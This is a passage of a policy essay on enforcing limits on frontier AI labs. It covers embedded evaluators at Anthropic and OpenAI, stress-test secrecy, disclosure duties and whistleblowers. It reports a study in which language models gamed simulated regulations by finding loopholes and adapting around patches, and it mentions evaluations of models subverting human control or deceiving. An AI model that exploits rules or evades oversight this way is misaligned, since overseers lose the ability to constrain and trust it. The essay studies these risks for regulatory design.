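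Some evidence suggests that examiners grew too close to the banks they supervised. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. The people he interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks and colleagues who avoided disagreement. Carmen Segarra, an examiner who had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, alleged that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs' conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied the allegation and said it had dismissed her for poor performance.

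Studies of larger samples are less damning. In 2014 David Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for banks in periods of strict enforcement. The opposite pattern would be more likely if regulators were going easy on banks in return for jobs. In 2020 Beverly Hirtle and colleagues found that banks which received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans and grew no more slowly than others. Close supervision therefore seems to help on average, even though individual teams have been too deferential. American law also makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised.

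### Keeping part of the test secret

The Federal Reserve also runs annual stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession and help set its capital requirement. It has published the scenario and a general description of its models, but for years it kept many of the details secret. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams (*Journal of Finance*, 2023), explains why. Suppose the regulator's model underestimates losses on one kind of property loan. If banks can see this, they will buy more of those loans, pass the test and be weaker than they look. Secrecy keeps them from knowing which risks the model will miss.

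In the same analysis, secrecy can lead a bank to avoid a useful investment for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams show that revealing some information may still be best, for example if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

The Federal Reserve has been disclosing more about its stress-test models. Banking groups sued it in December 2024 over the models' secrecy, arguing that the law required public comment on them. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published detailed descriptions of the models and proposed seeking comment on major changes in future. One of its governors, Michael Barr, voted against the proposal, warning that it would make the test easier to game. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to leave banks' stress-test requirements unchanged until 2027 while it considered the comments.

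For AI limits, the case for secrecy is stronger where a dangerous model that passes the tests would do severe harm. A law's definitions have to be public, but a regulator could keep secret the test tasks, when it will take readings and which projects it will audit. The tasks might not stay secret for long, because a lab that runs an evaluation on its own computers can record them. Evaluators would need new tasks each time or a secure machine of their own.

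### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR worked with Anthropic under three sets of terms in the second half of 2026. Under the loosest, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing. For METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, as Bot Mutiny reports. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that study, and did so heavily.

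The newest terms are more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners.

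A legislature can still be refused the evidence. On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because these were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. A bank cannot lawfully withhold information from its examiner on these grounds.

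In September, OpenAI's chief executive also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will test whether models try to subvert human control, and Transluce will review how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour.

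Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and may say publicly what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

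That restriction would matter a great deal under a limit on automated AI research, because a lab is likely to do its most advanced research with models it hasn't released.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

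Critics have objected to both companies' arrangements. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of the September promise.

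Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Still, METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, for example over the early warning threshold after seeing a private version of the company's August risk report.

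| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 terms | Transluce at OpenAI | US national bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | All the bank's affairs, by law |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but not on internal-only models | Reports stay confidential |
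| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No public report to redact |
| Power over the firm | Publicity | Publicity, and an appeal to a board committee | The agency can fine the bank, issue orders and remove managers |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, according to Gyges | Expires after six weeks | The agency, but not the bank |

The assessors can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but they can't make the lab do anything. A law could combine the two roles by having the regulator appoint the assessors for a fixed term, giving them a right to the lab's records and letting them publish their conclusions. It would also need to define what they check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing labs is premature, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might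 undermine human control and labs rarely make claims that outsiders can test. The objection is weaker for a compute-share cap, since an assessor can compare a claim about chip-hours with scheduling and billing records.

### Employees who report a scheme

An employee may know why a lab renamed a project, even though no log would record the reason. IFP recommends that Congress legislate whistleblower protections and incident reporting for automated AI research. California's SB 53 already gives special protection to employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who assigns chips to projects might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

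Whistleblower laws often protect people who report a violation, but a creative compliance scheme may not be one. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 for a similar reason, finding that she had complained about a breach of Federal Reserve guidance, which was not a law or regulation. A statute on AI limits should therefore protect anyone who reports an arrangement that they reasonably believe defeats the limit's purpose, even if it complies with the wording.

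Paying whistleblowers appears to bring more reports. The IRS pays informants between 15 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. In 2012 it paid the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million for information about tax evasion at UBS, although he had gone to prison for his own part in it. In a 2010 study of corporate fraud, Alexander Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of cases in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but the industry differs in other ways too, so money may not explain the whole gap.

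An AI regulator would not recover unpaid tax that it could use to reward whistleblowers. It could give them a share of the fine, but the fine would have to be large, because many lab employees own stock worth millions of dollars. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms. A law could void such agreements for anything an employee tells the regulator.

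### A disclosure duty without a promoter

The British and American disclosure regimes depend heavily on reports from advisers who sell the same scheme to many clients. A frontier lab can design a scheme for itself and never sell it. Britain already covers this case by requiring a company that devises its own scheme to report it, normally within 30 days of first using it. The duty to report an AI scheme would likewise have to fall mainly on the lab. Cloud companies could report unusual rental arrangements, but outside lawyers could report less because much of what clients tell them is privileged.

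A lab could be required to report any change in labels, entities, timing or measurement that lowers its reported research share without an equivalent cut in the research. The invented lab uses 45 of its 100 units of compute for capability research. If it moves 10 of those units to serving customers, it has nothing to report. If it relabels 10 of them as risk mitigation and the same teams keep running the same code, it must report the change within five days. It would also have to report adding 29 units of compute for serving customers, even if it was only meeting demand. With so few labs, the regulator could handle some harmless reports.

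In *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, Duff describes mandatory disclosure and promoter penalties as ways for an authority to get tougher when cooperation fails. Duff warns that getting tougher is hard to justify if no court has confirmed the authority's reading of an unclear law. A duty to disclose avoids some of this difficulty, because a lab must report a scheme even if it is lawful.

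Penalties based on an adviser's fees would not work here either, since there are no fees. The regulator could instead lower the lab's compute cap. If the lab hid 10 units of research for six months, its cap could fall by 10 units for the following year, so it would lose twice what it gained. The lab might still benefit overall if the hidden research was worth more than the research it later lost, and the regulator would need fines for such cases.

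### AI as a finder of loopholes

The security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI would find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules faster than legislators could close them. Specialist advice is expensive, which limits how many interpretations of a rule a firm can try. A frontier lab could have thousands of agents look for interpretations at little cost, using models that nobody outside the company has, and one good interpretation might be enough to escape a limit. There is no public evidence that a lab has done this.

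Wei Liu and colleagues tested the general idea in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They gave models a target to maximise in simulated settings governed by real past regulations, many of which had loopholes that legislators later closed. Without being told to look for loopholes, the models rediscovered 61.25 percent of the known ones and found some new ones. When the researchers patched the rules, the models adapted their strategies to the new wording, and repeated patches did not stop them. The main model was Qwen3-30B, a small open model far weaker than the best available now. The models may have rediscovered some loopholes because their training data described them, but that explains the new ones less well.

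Regulators can use the same tools. In 2022, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed that governments build a system called Shelter Check, which would search tax laws and proposed changes for unintended strategies so that officials could close them in advance. A legislature could have models look for loopholes in a draft definition of risk mitigation for months before publishing it, while a lab could start only when it saw the text. Regulators could also leave labs less room for creative compliance by forbidding everything outside a short list of approved activities.

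Officials are likely to be slower once the law is in force. Suppose a lab's agents find a new reading of SB 27 the day after each quarterly review, and the state closes it at the next one. Four such readings would keep the lab outside the cap for almost the whole year. A five-day disclosure duty and a power to act from the date of an announcement would cut each gap to about a week. The state would also need models as capable as the lab's own, and the law could require the lab to provide them on state-controlled computers. Because the models in the experiment also got around the patches, officials should run the same search on every amendment before adopting it.
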